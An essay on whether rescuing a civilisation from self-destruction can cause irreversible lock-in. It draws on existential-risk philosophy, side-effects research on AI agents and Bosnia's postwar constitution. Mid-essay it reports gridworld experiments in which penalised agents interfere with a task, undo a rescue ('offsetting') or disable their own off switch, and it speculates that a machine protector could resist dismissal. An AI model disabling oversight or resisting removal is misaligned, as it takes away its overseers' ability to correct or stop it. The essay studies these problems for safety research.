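# Preventive intervention as a source of irreversible lock-in

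## The case for rescue and the objection from lock-in

In preventive intervention, one party uses its power to stop another from bringing disaster on itself, as when someone takes the car keys from a drunk friend. It becomes an issue for whole societies once a society can destroy itself and something stronger is close enough to stop it. The usual defence of intervening is that destruction is final, whereas a civilisation that survives and resents its rescuer can still complain, resist and recover. This defence assumes that the rescue leaves the civilisation able to recover, but some rescues would remove that ability.

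### A running example

Suppose a civilisation of a billion people, with many independent states, discovers a weapon that any small group can build. One device destroys a city. The parts are cheap, the instructions fit on a page, and the discovery is already public. Almost nobody wants to use the weapon, but if one person in a million does, that is a thousand people, probably more than the number of large cities in the civilisation.

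A *protector* is watching. This is an agent with enough power to stop the civilisation's self-destruction and, by assumption, good intentions. It might be a foreign empire, one of the civilisation's own states grown far stronger than the rest, or a machine. It has three responses open to it:

- A *one-off intervention*: the protector removes the danger once and leaves. It might destroy the planet's whole stock of some ingredient without which the weapon does not work.
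- A *standing restriction*: the protector polices this one activity for as long as the danger lasts, and leaves everything else to the inhabitants.
- *Guardianship*: the protector takes over general government, perhaps on the ground that a society which produced this weapon will produce another.

Any of these interventions, if it works, saves the civilisation, but they leave the inhabitants with very different options. After the one-off intervention, they lack an ingredient. Under guardianship, they cannot choose their rulers, and if nobody can remove the guardian, their descendants cannot either. An *open future* is one in which the civilisation survives and can still revise its institutions, rulers and values.

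### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The protector wants to avert an *existential catastrophe*, an event that permanently destroys most of a civilisation's potential, by extinction or otherwise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) gives several reasons for not treating the term as a synonym for extinction.

Every species eventually goes extinct, if only through the heat death of the universe, so at most premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Humans might also evolve into, or give way to, successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling, which need not be a loss. The definition then becomes the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This is still too narrow, because it leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never climb back above subsistence, a change of climate that permanently cuts the number of people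 the Earth can feed, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Philosophers also dispute whether extinction would be bad at all, and some who doubt that it would be would still count permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

Greaves's own preferred definition uses *expected value*, the average value of all the ways the future could go, each weighted by how probable the evidence makes it. An event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In simplified notation the condition is

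E − E_C > α (E − E_X)

where E is the expected value before the event, E_C the expected value given what the event would bring about, and E_X the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction α is deliberately vague; Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent reasonable too. The phrase "what the event would bring about" excludes mere bad news. In her case *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship has made itself permanent without its subjects knowing. If they found out, the discovery would inform them of a catastrophe, but the catastrophe was the takeover.

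Defining potential as the best future that is still possible would be simpler, but it would miss some catastrophes. Greaves illustrates this with a second case, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global tyranny has about a 1 per cent chance of ever falling. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, permanent dictatorship 5 and an open future 100, and that the expected value before the takeover is 80. The takeover cuts expected value to about 6 (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100), a loss of about 93 per cent. The best possible future is still worth 100, so the simpler definition would count no loss of potential.

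This test also applies to well-meaning regimes. Guardianship could meet it even with every inhabitant alive and fed, provided that the life it makes permanent is sufficiently worse than the one it rules out. Much depends on the baseline. Permanent guardianship may be an immense loss compared with prospects the day before the weapon was discovered, but a gain compared with prospects the day after, when ruin was nearly certain.

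### Lock-in and singletons

*Lock-in* is a state in which the members of a society can no longer change some important feature of it, or almost certainly never will, even if they want to. *What is lock in*, by Formation Research, surveys several uses of the term. Lukas Finnveden counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. William MacAskill uses the term for an ideology or value system that takes control of a region or the world and then persists for an extremely long time. The survey itself defines lock-in as a feature staying stable for a long time, which is broad enough to include the pyramids of Giza.

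A rescue should be judged by whether people could change the resulting arrangement if they wanted to, whether or not they do want to, rather than by how stable it is. A constitution that lasts a thousand years because each generation freely votes to keep it has not closed off any alternatives. *What is lock in* reproduces Toby Ord's classification of unrecoverable dystopias. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody likes the arrangement but people cannot coordinate to replace it. In an *enforced* one, a small group imposes it on the rest. In a *desired* one, people want the world they have, though it falls far short of what they could have achieved. A protector could produce any of these. It could produce the desired kind by raising a population that is grateful for its guardian and has no working means of dismissing it.

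Some lock-in may be welcome. The survey's candidates include permanently preventing extinction and permanently refusing to ban criticism. It also cites MacAskill's worry that lock-in that seems good today may look parochial to later generations, much as a past generation's attempt to make slavery permanent would look to people now.

A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. On his account, a singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible in daily life and only enforces certain background conditions, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because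 its followers favour one another. A singleton may contain great variety, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants may elect it.

A guardian over the whole civilisation is plainly a singleton if nobody can challenge it. A standing restriction, under which the protector polices only the weapon, is harder to classify. This protector does not set taxes or draw borders, but it must be able to defeat any state that tries to expel its inspectors, so it already has most of the guardian's power.

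### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for building such powers in advance. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been discovered.

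His main illustration, "easy nukes", is the model for the running example. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce, but suppose that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. A ban on physics would have made the dismissed physicists wonder about the reason, and confiscating glass would still have left shards everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people curious about the result would have destroyed cities.

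The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
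2. There is limited capacity for global governance, and so no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors follow self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By "devastation" he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He chose this threshold, which is much lower than existential catastrophe, because he thinks preventing a disaster well short of extinction could outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance or world government. But a civilisation can recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, so a permanent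 remedy for such a disaster needs a stronger justification than one for extinction.

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. The first is to restrict technological development. Halting it altogether would require inventive activity to nearly cease everywhere, and he writes that the resulting permanent stagnation would be "an existential catastrophe in its own right". Forgoing a few especially dangerous lines of research is sensible but protects only against dangers that someone has foreseen. The second is to change people's motives, which does little against a weapon like the one in the example because a few exceptions are enough to cause catastrophe. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this sort of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The remaining two are preventive policing and global governance.

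Bostrom thinks that general safety needs both policing within states and an authority over them, because different dangers call for different remedies. If anyone can build a weapon, states must intercept the builders before they finish. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software sorts the footage, and officers follow up whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. An authority over states is needed for weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, and for pollution that every state has an incentive to continue, because domestic policing addresses neither. Some dangers require both remedies, because if one person can start a pandemic that kills billions, a single state that declines to watch its citizens puts everyone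 at risk.

Such an authority could be a multilateral institution, or it could be a protector in the form of one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest. Bostrom notes that either would satisfy his hypothesis.

His argument gives a *pro tanto* reason to build these things, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He acknowledges that a captured world government might never allow experiments with alternatives, and he adds that there may be too little warning to build safeguards on demand. He does not conclude whether, on balance, anyone should build these things.

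### The argument in five steps

The objection from lock-in begins with the same fact as the case for rescue, the finality of the disaster.

1. Averting an irreversible loss is a strong reason to act, because doing so keeps choices open.
2. Some interventions that would avert the loss are irreversible too.
3. These interventions also close choices.
4. So the reason in step 1 counts on both sides.
5. So the irreversibility of the catastrophe cannot by itself justify the rescue.

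Step 1 rests on *option value*, the value of keeping a choice available until more is known. A civilisation that is unsure how it ought to live has reason to stay in a position to find out, and one can accept this without adding up anyone's welfare. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay published by Forethought, cites a different reason in Bostrom's earlier claim that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He made the claim for utilitarians who rank outcomes by total welfare and are neutral about risk, and it depends on how much value the future may hold. The two reasons can lead to different judgements of a rescue that leaves people with good lives but no say in them. Total welfare may be high, but most of the choices that made survival worth protecting, on the option-value view, are gone.

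Although Bostrom does not oppose prevention, his own work is good evidence that some rescues are irreversible. Ending all invention would remove the danger of black balls but cause permanent stagnation. He suggests in the 2005 note that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Even a standing restriction that in principle ends when the danger does may never end, because the world stays vulnerable for as long as nobody finds a defence against the weapon and people can still make it. This does not show that *every* effective rescue is irreversible, but the argument does not require that.

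One reply to step 3 is that some choices are not worth keeping. Hardly anyone in the running example wants the freedom to destroy a city, and Bostrom's case covers only acts that a very large supermajority strongly opposes. If a restriction stayed within that limit, step 3 would be true but would hardly count against it. Step 3 is a stronger objection to guardianship, which takes away choices that people do want, and to any restriction whose machinery the protector could use for other purposes.

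Lock-in can count on both sides and still count much more heavily on one, since extinction closes every choice and guardianship closes only some. A defender of rescue will say that this difference settles the running example, and may well be right. But the defender is then comparing how much each outcome closes, for how long and with what probability, and no longer relying only on the fact that extinction is final. Step 5 requires only this comparison. It doesn't affect the other reasons for rescue, above all the deaths of a billion people, which would be terrible even if someone could refound the civilisation afterwards.

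*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger objection that empowering a global government probably raises existential risk overall, even if the urn does contain a black ball. If that is correct, guardianship fails by the rescuer's own standard, and concern for keeping choices open counts entirely against it. The five steps do not depend on this objection, because they apply even to a guardian that is certain to prevent the catastrophe and would never cause another.

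They also do not amount to a ban on irreversible acts. Such a ban would rule out permanent guardianship, but it would also rule out doing nothing, since leaving the civilisation to its weapon is as irreversible as anything the protector might do. If destroying the ingredient would work, the protector can do that and leave, while barely limiting anyone's choices. If only guardianship would work, it may still be justified, but the protector must explain how likely ruin was, why no lesser intervention would have prevented it, and what the inhabitants will still be able to change.

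## Irreversibility: what it means, for whom, and compared with what

In one sense every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and cannot get that afternoon back. Likewise, a couple who can divorce easily will still have been married. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends largely on how one describes it. A government that builds a highway in May can remove it later, but cannot change what it did with the land in May.

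In this sense the protector cannot avoid doing something irreversible, because even a day spent waiting cannot be recovered. "Irreversible" needs a narrower meaning to be useful in choosing between rescue and restraint.

### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible damage to the environment have one of two narrower ideas in mind.

One sense of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns flexibility. A decision is irreversible in this sense if it commits resources or closes options that the decision-maker cannot recover when better information arrives. A company that spends money on an advertising campaign, instead of keeping it in the bank, cannot get it back. The company also loses option value, which is the value of being able to choose differently later. Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle rests on this idea and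 recommends paying a premium to preserve option value.

The other comes from environmental ethics and concerns uniqueness. If a species of tiger dies out, no sum of money and no other animal can replace it. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that people do not value them on the same scale as money. He adds that this does not make them infinitely valuable, because people will pay only a limited amount to save a species. He also discusses a wild river, which engineers could replace with an artificial watercourse, though anyone who valued the river for its origins and history would still have lost it.

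A civilisation can lose what is unique about it without losing its choice of futures, and the reverse is also possible. If a war burns every library and temple but spares the people and their institutions, the survivors can still live in almost any way they choose, though much that was unique is gone. A dictator who preserves every temple but imprisons every critic takes away that choice while keeping the temples intact. Extinction causes both losses. If a protector let the inhabitants die and then repopulated the planet from stored embryos, the newcomers might have a wide choice of futures, but they would be a replacement for the old civilisation, as the artificial watercourse is for the river.

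Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a repair may be possible but inadequate, and that outsiders may never know whether it is adequate. Most protectors would be outsiders, so one could rebuild the temples stone by stone without learning whether it had restored what their users cared about.

### Four dimensions

Both kinds of loss come in degrees. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, with the useful question being what reversal would cost, and he ties irreversibility to a "relevant timescale". *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also considers who does the reversing, in a definition written for software agents that make payments and send emails. Under this definition, an action has side effects if it changes certain things outside the agent, such as financial ledgers, and the agent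 cannot freely and instantly undo the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. A payment therefore has side effects even if the recipient would probably return the money, because the return depends on the recipient.

For a civilisation, four things matter:

- The cost of reversal. This includes lives and effort as well as money, and it can rise without any change in the law. Sunstein cites an American judge, Stephen Breyer, who observed in an environmental case that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it stands, even if they keep every right to do so.
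- The time reversal takes. A change that people can undo in 300 years is irreversible for everyone now alive.
- Who is able to reverse it. It could be anyone, a large majority, a single ruler or nobody.
- How much of the future it affects. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein points out, and calls for no special precautions.

The table places five outcomes on these dimensions. The entries are rough, and for some of the outcomes they depend on details.

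| Outcome | Cost of reversal | Time needed | Who can reverse it | How much of the future it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No cost would suffice | Never | Nobody | All of it |
| Collapse with possible recovery | Rebuilding almost everything; the dead stay dead | Centuries or more | The survivors and their descendants | A long stretch, or all of it if recovery fails |
| Permanent dictatorship | More than the subjects can pay; little for the ruler | Never for the subjects; perhaps a day for the ruler | The ruler | Most of what the subjects might have chosen |
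| Constitution that is hard to amend | Years of persuasion, or a revolution | Years or decades | A large majority | Mainly how people make political decisions |
| Banned technology | Repeal, and relearning lost skills | Usually years | Whoever controls the ban | One line of development and whatever would have grown from it |

Dictatorship is the clearest case of an arrangement that is reversible for some people but not for others. A ruler who could restore elections tomorrow may sincerely call it reversible, while the subjects have no way to end it. Here, a change is therefore irreversible if the people affected cannot undo it within the time that matters and without more sacrifice than they could bear.

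The constitution is unusual because its drafters wanted it to be rigid. Sunstein compares constitutions with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens. People sometimes choose to give up flexibility because they distrust their own later judgement, or because a commitment deters an enemy. A civilisation could also bind itself by inviting a protector in, but later generations would then be bound by an invitation they did not make.

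The technology ban could fall almost anywhere on the scale. If the inhabitants pass it and can repeal it, they lose little more than the years they went without the technology. If a protector enforces the same ban and will not discuss it, the ban is as hard for the inhabitants to reverse as the dictatorship, though it affects much less of their future.

### The states still within reach

A more formal account starts from the *reachable set*, which is all the states a civilisation can still get to from its current one. An act is irreversible in the strict sense if the state before the act is no longer in the set. An act closes options if it removes at least one state from the set.

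Researchers at the AI company DeepMind turned this into a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a software agent to do its job without needless damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. They defined the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the largest achievable expected value of γ^N

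where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much delay counts against a route. If no route exists, R is 0. Suppose that a step is a year and γ is 0.99. A state ten years away then has reachability 0.90, and one a hundred years away has 0.37. If γ is exactly 1, delay stops mattering and R becomes the probability of ever arriving by the best available plan. In Greaves's case of the dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch, this probability is about 0.01.

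The formula therefore covers time and probability but, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, not the harm done along the way. A revolution that killed a tenth of the population would count as an easy reversal if it took only a week.

The simplest way to score an act is by how hard it makes returning to some reference state, or 1 − R. But every irreversible act then gets the maximum score of 1, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this score in a *gridworld*, a small simulated world of squares, where a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Neither push let the agent return exactly to its starting state, so both got the same score, and the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

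Their remedy, *relative reachability*, takes every state into account:

d(s; b) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is the baseline state it is compared with. Jamming the box in the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so it receives a larger penalty. With this measure, the agent took the longer route.

On any such measure, no outcome is worse for the civilisation than extinction. The planet will still change as mountains erode and seas dry up, but nobody will be left to steer it. Lock-in leaves the civilisation with fewer futures to choose from, though there may still be very many. Under a guardian that forbids only self-government, people could still choose among countless kinds of music, cities and religion.

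### Why counting is not enough

A large set of reachable futures may still lack the ones that matter most. Suppose a civilisation can reach ten kinds of future and a guardian closes only the one in which people govern themselves. If every future counts equally, the loss is 10 per cent. If self-government is the source of nearly everything these people value, the real loss is far larger. The count also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. If someone splits one of the nine remaining futures into a thousand according to the colour of its flags, the measured loss falls to about a tenth of one per cent, even though nobody's life changes.

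Physical size is an even worse guide. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, retells a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison.

Netting gains against losses causes a further problem. A guardian that ends self-government might also provide spaceflight and cures for diseases, leaving the inhabitants with more reachable states than before. This would count as an improvement under a measure based only on the number of reachable states. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same objection to *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, which could stay the same if the agent destroyed one object and replaced it with another.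 Relative reachability avoids this problem because the "max" in its formula stops a gain in the reachability of one state from cancelling a loss in the reachability of another.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. This would solve the problem of the flags, but someone has to supply the weights. A main reason for keeping options open is that the civilisation does not yet know which of them are valuable, so weights fixed today would build today's opinions into the measure. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tries to avoid this by measuring people's power to bring about whatever they might come to want, on the ground that preferences change and nobody can identify them reliably. But this comes close to counting options again. Probably no measure can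 be neutral about what is valuable and still distinguish trivial options from important ones. A modest compromise would be to give extra weight to the ability to revise institutions, rulers and values, since people need it to act on what they learn later.

Whether an act counts as irreversible also depends on whose reachable set one measures. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) observes that the measures in this line of research record what an act closes off for the agent, not what humans can do. The difference could be serious when the agent is a guardian. A guardian that can restore self-government whenever it likes has lost nothing from its own set, so by that measure permanent guardianship is fully reversible. Assessments should instead use the inhabitants' set, calculated from the plans they could carry out even if the guardian refused to cooperate.

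### The baseline problem

Relative reachability compares the current state with a baseline, and Naiff and Goel call the choice of baseline the *baseline problem*. Two natural baselines for a protector are the world as it was when the protector arrived and the world as it would have become if the protector had done nothing. These are the same if nothing else is changing, and they differ most when the inhabitants are about to destroy themselves.

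Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 how much this choice can affect an agent's behaviour. Their agent learned by trial and error to maximise a reward for its task minus a penalty for departing from the baseline. In the sushi test, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, while a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer at the far end, who would eat it. The agent could reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocked the dish off the belt. The researchers scaled the results so that 1 meant leaving the sushi alone and 0 meant interfering.

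When the baseline was the starting state, the agent with the relative reachability penalty removed the sushi and scored 0. A meal is irreversible, because once the customer has eaten, no state with that dish on the belt is reachable. The agent did not cause the meal, but it could reduce its penalty by preventing it. With an inaction baseline, the agent compared its world with one in which it had done nothing. The customer eats in that world too, so the meal no longer added to the penalty. The agent left the dish alone and scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

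The simpler 1 − R penalty did not cause interference even with the starting state as its baseline, but only because the moving belt made that state unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's behaviour.

A protector that followed the starting-state rule would stop the civilisation from using its weapon. It would also have a reason to stop the inhabitants from abolishing a monarchy or letting an old language die out, if they could not undo these things. A protector that used the inaction baseline would leave the inhabitants free to make such decisions, but it would also count their self-destruction as something that would have happened anyway.

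The vase test exposed a different fault. The belt now carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. With an inaction baseline, several versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The baseline was the world where the agent did nothing and the vase broke, so the agent kept incurring a penalty while the vase was intact. Researchers call this *offsetting*. A protector penalized in the same way would have a reason to give back the weapon it had removed.

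The agents that ignored delay and penalised only lost options did not do this, because they could always have put the vase back. Taking it off the belt therefore removed no options, and there was no penalty to offset. Another remedy is the *stepwise* inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced and Krakovna and colleagues adapted. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each act then incurs its penalty once, and undoing it later brings no benefit. Every version of the agent with this baseline passed the vase test.

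A further test let the agent disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the relative reachability agents penalized only for lost options disabled it, whereas those penalized for any change in options, including gains, left it alone. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and loses its options, so staying on cannot count as a loss compared with doing nothing. A protector told only to avoid closing options might reason the same way about the inhabitants' means of dismissing it.

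The tests show that a harmless-sounding rule with no reference to sushi or vases can give an agent a reason to take a stranger's sushi or break a vase it has just saved. But these worlds contain only a handful of squares, and the researchers say the exact calculation is impractical in anything larger. The tests are not evidence about how an empire or a powerful machine would behave.

### Later work on baselines

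Later papers stated the problem more precisely but did not solve it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with its task removed and only its concern for future options left, some course of action does better than the default. A protector with this incentive would have reason to intervene even if it had no mission.

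In their version of the sushi test, an agent that simply valued future options interfered once per episode, while an agent that also used a default course of action as its baseline never interfered. An approximation that used a neural network and needed less compute cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. Their proof that the method removes the incentive to interfere covers only deterministic environments, and they leave open how to choose the default.

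Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018, but their 2020 paper recommends measuring from the beginning. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the broken vase becomes part of the default as soon as the door is open, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. Measuring from the beginning gives the agent a reason to close it, but can also bring back the incentive to undo a rescue.

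*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes undoing the means from undoing the purpose. Closing a door that was opened along the way undoes a means, which is good. Putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt undoes the purpose. Likewise, a protector should dismantle its checkpoints when they are no longer needed, but should not hand back the weapon it confiscated. Lindner and colleagues found that existing baselines either allowed both kinds of undoing or prevented both, and called the problem unsolved. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can itself be harmful, because others may have made decisions that depend on it. A guardian that leaves abruptly after a century could cause this kind of harm.

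It is also unclear what doing nothing means. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving a car, inaction means a crash. The 2018 paper had already noted that on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. A guardian on whom everyone has come to depend raises a similar problem. If its departure would bring chaos, almost any abuse short of chaos looks harmless by comparison, including abuses that made people dependent in the first place.

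A protector that does nothing is also different from no protector. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's presence alone can influence its surroundings. If the inhabitants know that a protector is watching, they may not build defences that they otherwise would have. If the protector then stays idle, they are worse off than if it had never existed.

People still have to specify the baseline. The 2026 definition for software agents that make payments allows a contract to define what counts as doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses a baseline to measure how much an agent changes its environment, not how well things turn out. It also describes a different standard, proposed by Kosoy in 2021, based on the expected performance of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human. Applied loosely to a protector, this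 suggests comparing an intervention with what the inhabitants would do if they could direct the protector's power themselves. This baseline would be harder to estimate than the others, but it would give weight to what the inhabitants want.

### How one rule can demand or forbid rescue

The running example shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose the civilisation could reach ten equally important kinds of future on the day before it discovered the weapon. If the protector does nothing, ruin is certain and none of them remains. Guardianship leaves four. Destroying the ingredient leaves nine, because one kind of future needed it. The last three columns give each response's penalty, as a share of the ten futures, under three versions of a rule against irreversible change.

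| Response | Futures left | Losses compared with the day before | Losses compared with doing nothing | Any change compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guardianship | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Destroy the ingredient | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

A rule that penalises losses compared with the day before requires a rescue, and favours the one that leaves more futures open. A rule that penalises losses compared with doing nothing permits everything, including permanent guardianship, because a civilisation that was about to die had no options to lose. A rule that penalises any change from what would have happened forbids rescue, and gives the largest penalty to the rescue that leaves the most futures open. All three rules use the same facts and treat the ten futures as equally valuable.

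Ruin will rarely be certain. If its probability is only 20 per cent, each of the ten futures has an 80 per cent chance of remaining open without the protector. Compared with doing nothing, guardianship then loses 0.48 (six futures at 0.8 each, divided by ten) and destroying the ingredient loses 0.08. Doing nothing scores 0 however likely ruin is. With this baseline, a higher risk of ruin weakens the objection to rescue, but any reason in favour of rescue has to come from something else, such as the lives at stake. Krakovna and colleagues exclude the bad results of a default course from an agent's side effects because the agent did not cause them, but whether allowing a disaster is morally better than causing one is a separate question.

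Comparing the rescues with each other requires no baseline, because destroying the ingredient leaves nine futures and guardianship leaves four, whatever would have happened without the protector. Deciding whether the protector should intervene at all does require a baseline, and an act's irreversibility does not determine which one to use.

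## Institutions fixed in place by a rescue

In the example with ten possible futures, the number that each rescue left open was fixed from the first day. But rescuers usually leave institutions behind, and these can become harder to change as people adapt to them. An arrangement that everyone considered temporary when the fighting stopped may still be in force thirty years later, even if hardly anyone would choose it again.

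### How an emergency settlement becomes permanent

Negotiators ending a war need the consent of whoever could restart it. Each armed party fears that the others will turn the new state against it, so each demands a veto, and the negotiators agree because people are dying while they talk. Politicians then organise around the veto, because a party that claims to defend one community can win votes by blocking laws on its behalf, while a party that appeals to everyone has no veto to offer. Removing the vetoes later requires the consent of the parties that hold them.

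A reform can fail in this way even if it would benefit the country as a whole. Suppose three parties share power, and the present arrangement is worth 3 a year to each. A reform would be worth 7 to the first, 6 to the second and 2 to the third. The total would rise from 9 to 15, but the third party would lose, and it has a veto. If the other two each paid it 1 a year, all three would gain. But the reform abolishes the veto, so the third party couldn't make them keep paying, and it refuses. Economists call this a commitment problem.

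If the third party's neighbours tried to drive its people out a few years ago, the veto may be the only protection it trusts, so its motives need not be cynical.

### Bosnia's constitution

In November 1995 the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia agreed on a peace at an air base in Dayton, Ohio, under heavy US pressure and after a NATO bombing campaign. The war had killed about 100,000 people, and the peace has held since. Bosnia's constitution is Annex 4 of the agreement, and Bosnians never voted on it.

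The constitution divides the country into two largely self-governing entities: Republika Srpska, where most people are Serbs, and the Federation, where most are Bosniaks or Croats. The state has a three-member Presidency. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb.

Parliament has two chambers, and a minority can stop a law in either:

- In the House of Peoples, which has five delegates from each of the three peoples, any three delegates from the same people can declare that a proposal harms its vital interests. The proposal then needs a majority within each of the three groups.
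- The House of Representatives has 42 members, 14 of them from Republika Srpska. A law fails if two-thirds of the members from either entity vote against it, so ten members from Republika Srpska are enough.

A constitutional amendment must pass both chambers, with a two-thirds majority in the House of Representatives, so a proposal to weaken the vetoes is itself subject to them. In 2006 a package of reforms that the United States had helped to negotiate won 26 votes in the House, two short of the number required. Some of those who voted against it were defending their own position, but a leading Bosniak party opposed it because it left the entity veto in place. Parliament did pass one amendment, in 2009, on the status of the small district of Brčko, so amendment is possible, at least if it leaves the main bargain alone.

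The best-known challenge to that bargain came from Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish. Neither could stand for the Presidency or the House of Peoples, because the constitution reserves those seats for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In December 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* that this was discrimination. The judges accepted that the negotiators at Dayton had needed the approval of the three peoples to end a war marked by genocide and ethnic cleansing, but held that Bosnia could keep power-sharing without shutting all other citizens out of these offices.

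Bosnia is legally bound to comply, but its parties have never agreed on what should replace the rule. In return for reform, Croat parties have asked for a guarantee that Croat voters will choose the Croat member of the Presidency, because Bosniaks outnumber Croats in the Federation and can elect a Croat whom most Croats oppose. Serb parties have insisted that Republika Srpska keep electing its own member. The European Union delayed an association agreement with Bosnia for several years to press for compliance, then dropped the condition, and the agreement came into force in 2015 without the reform. In 2016 the court ruled for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak who could not stand for the Presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska. By mid-2025, four general elections after the 2009 judgment, the ethnic conditions were still in place.

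Most of Bosnia's parties want a different constitution but disagree on which one. In this one respect, the country resembles what Ord calls an undesired dystopia, though it is not a dystopia.

### The Bonn powers

The Dayton agreement also created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the peace. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of countries and international organisations, supervises the post. In December 1997, when local politicians were blocking much of the agreement, the council met in Bonn and endorsed much wider powers for the office. These "Bonn powers" let the High Representative impose laws and remove public officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026).

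Bosnia's High Representative can get past a veto on ordinary laws by imposing them, sometimes with good results. In 1998, the High Representative imposed a common car number plate that no longer showed which side of the former front line a driver came from, and people began to travel more freely. Successive High Representatives have nevertheless not changed the ethnic power-sharing arrangement in the state constitution.

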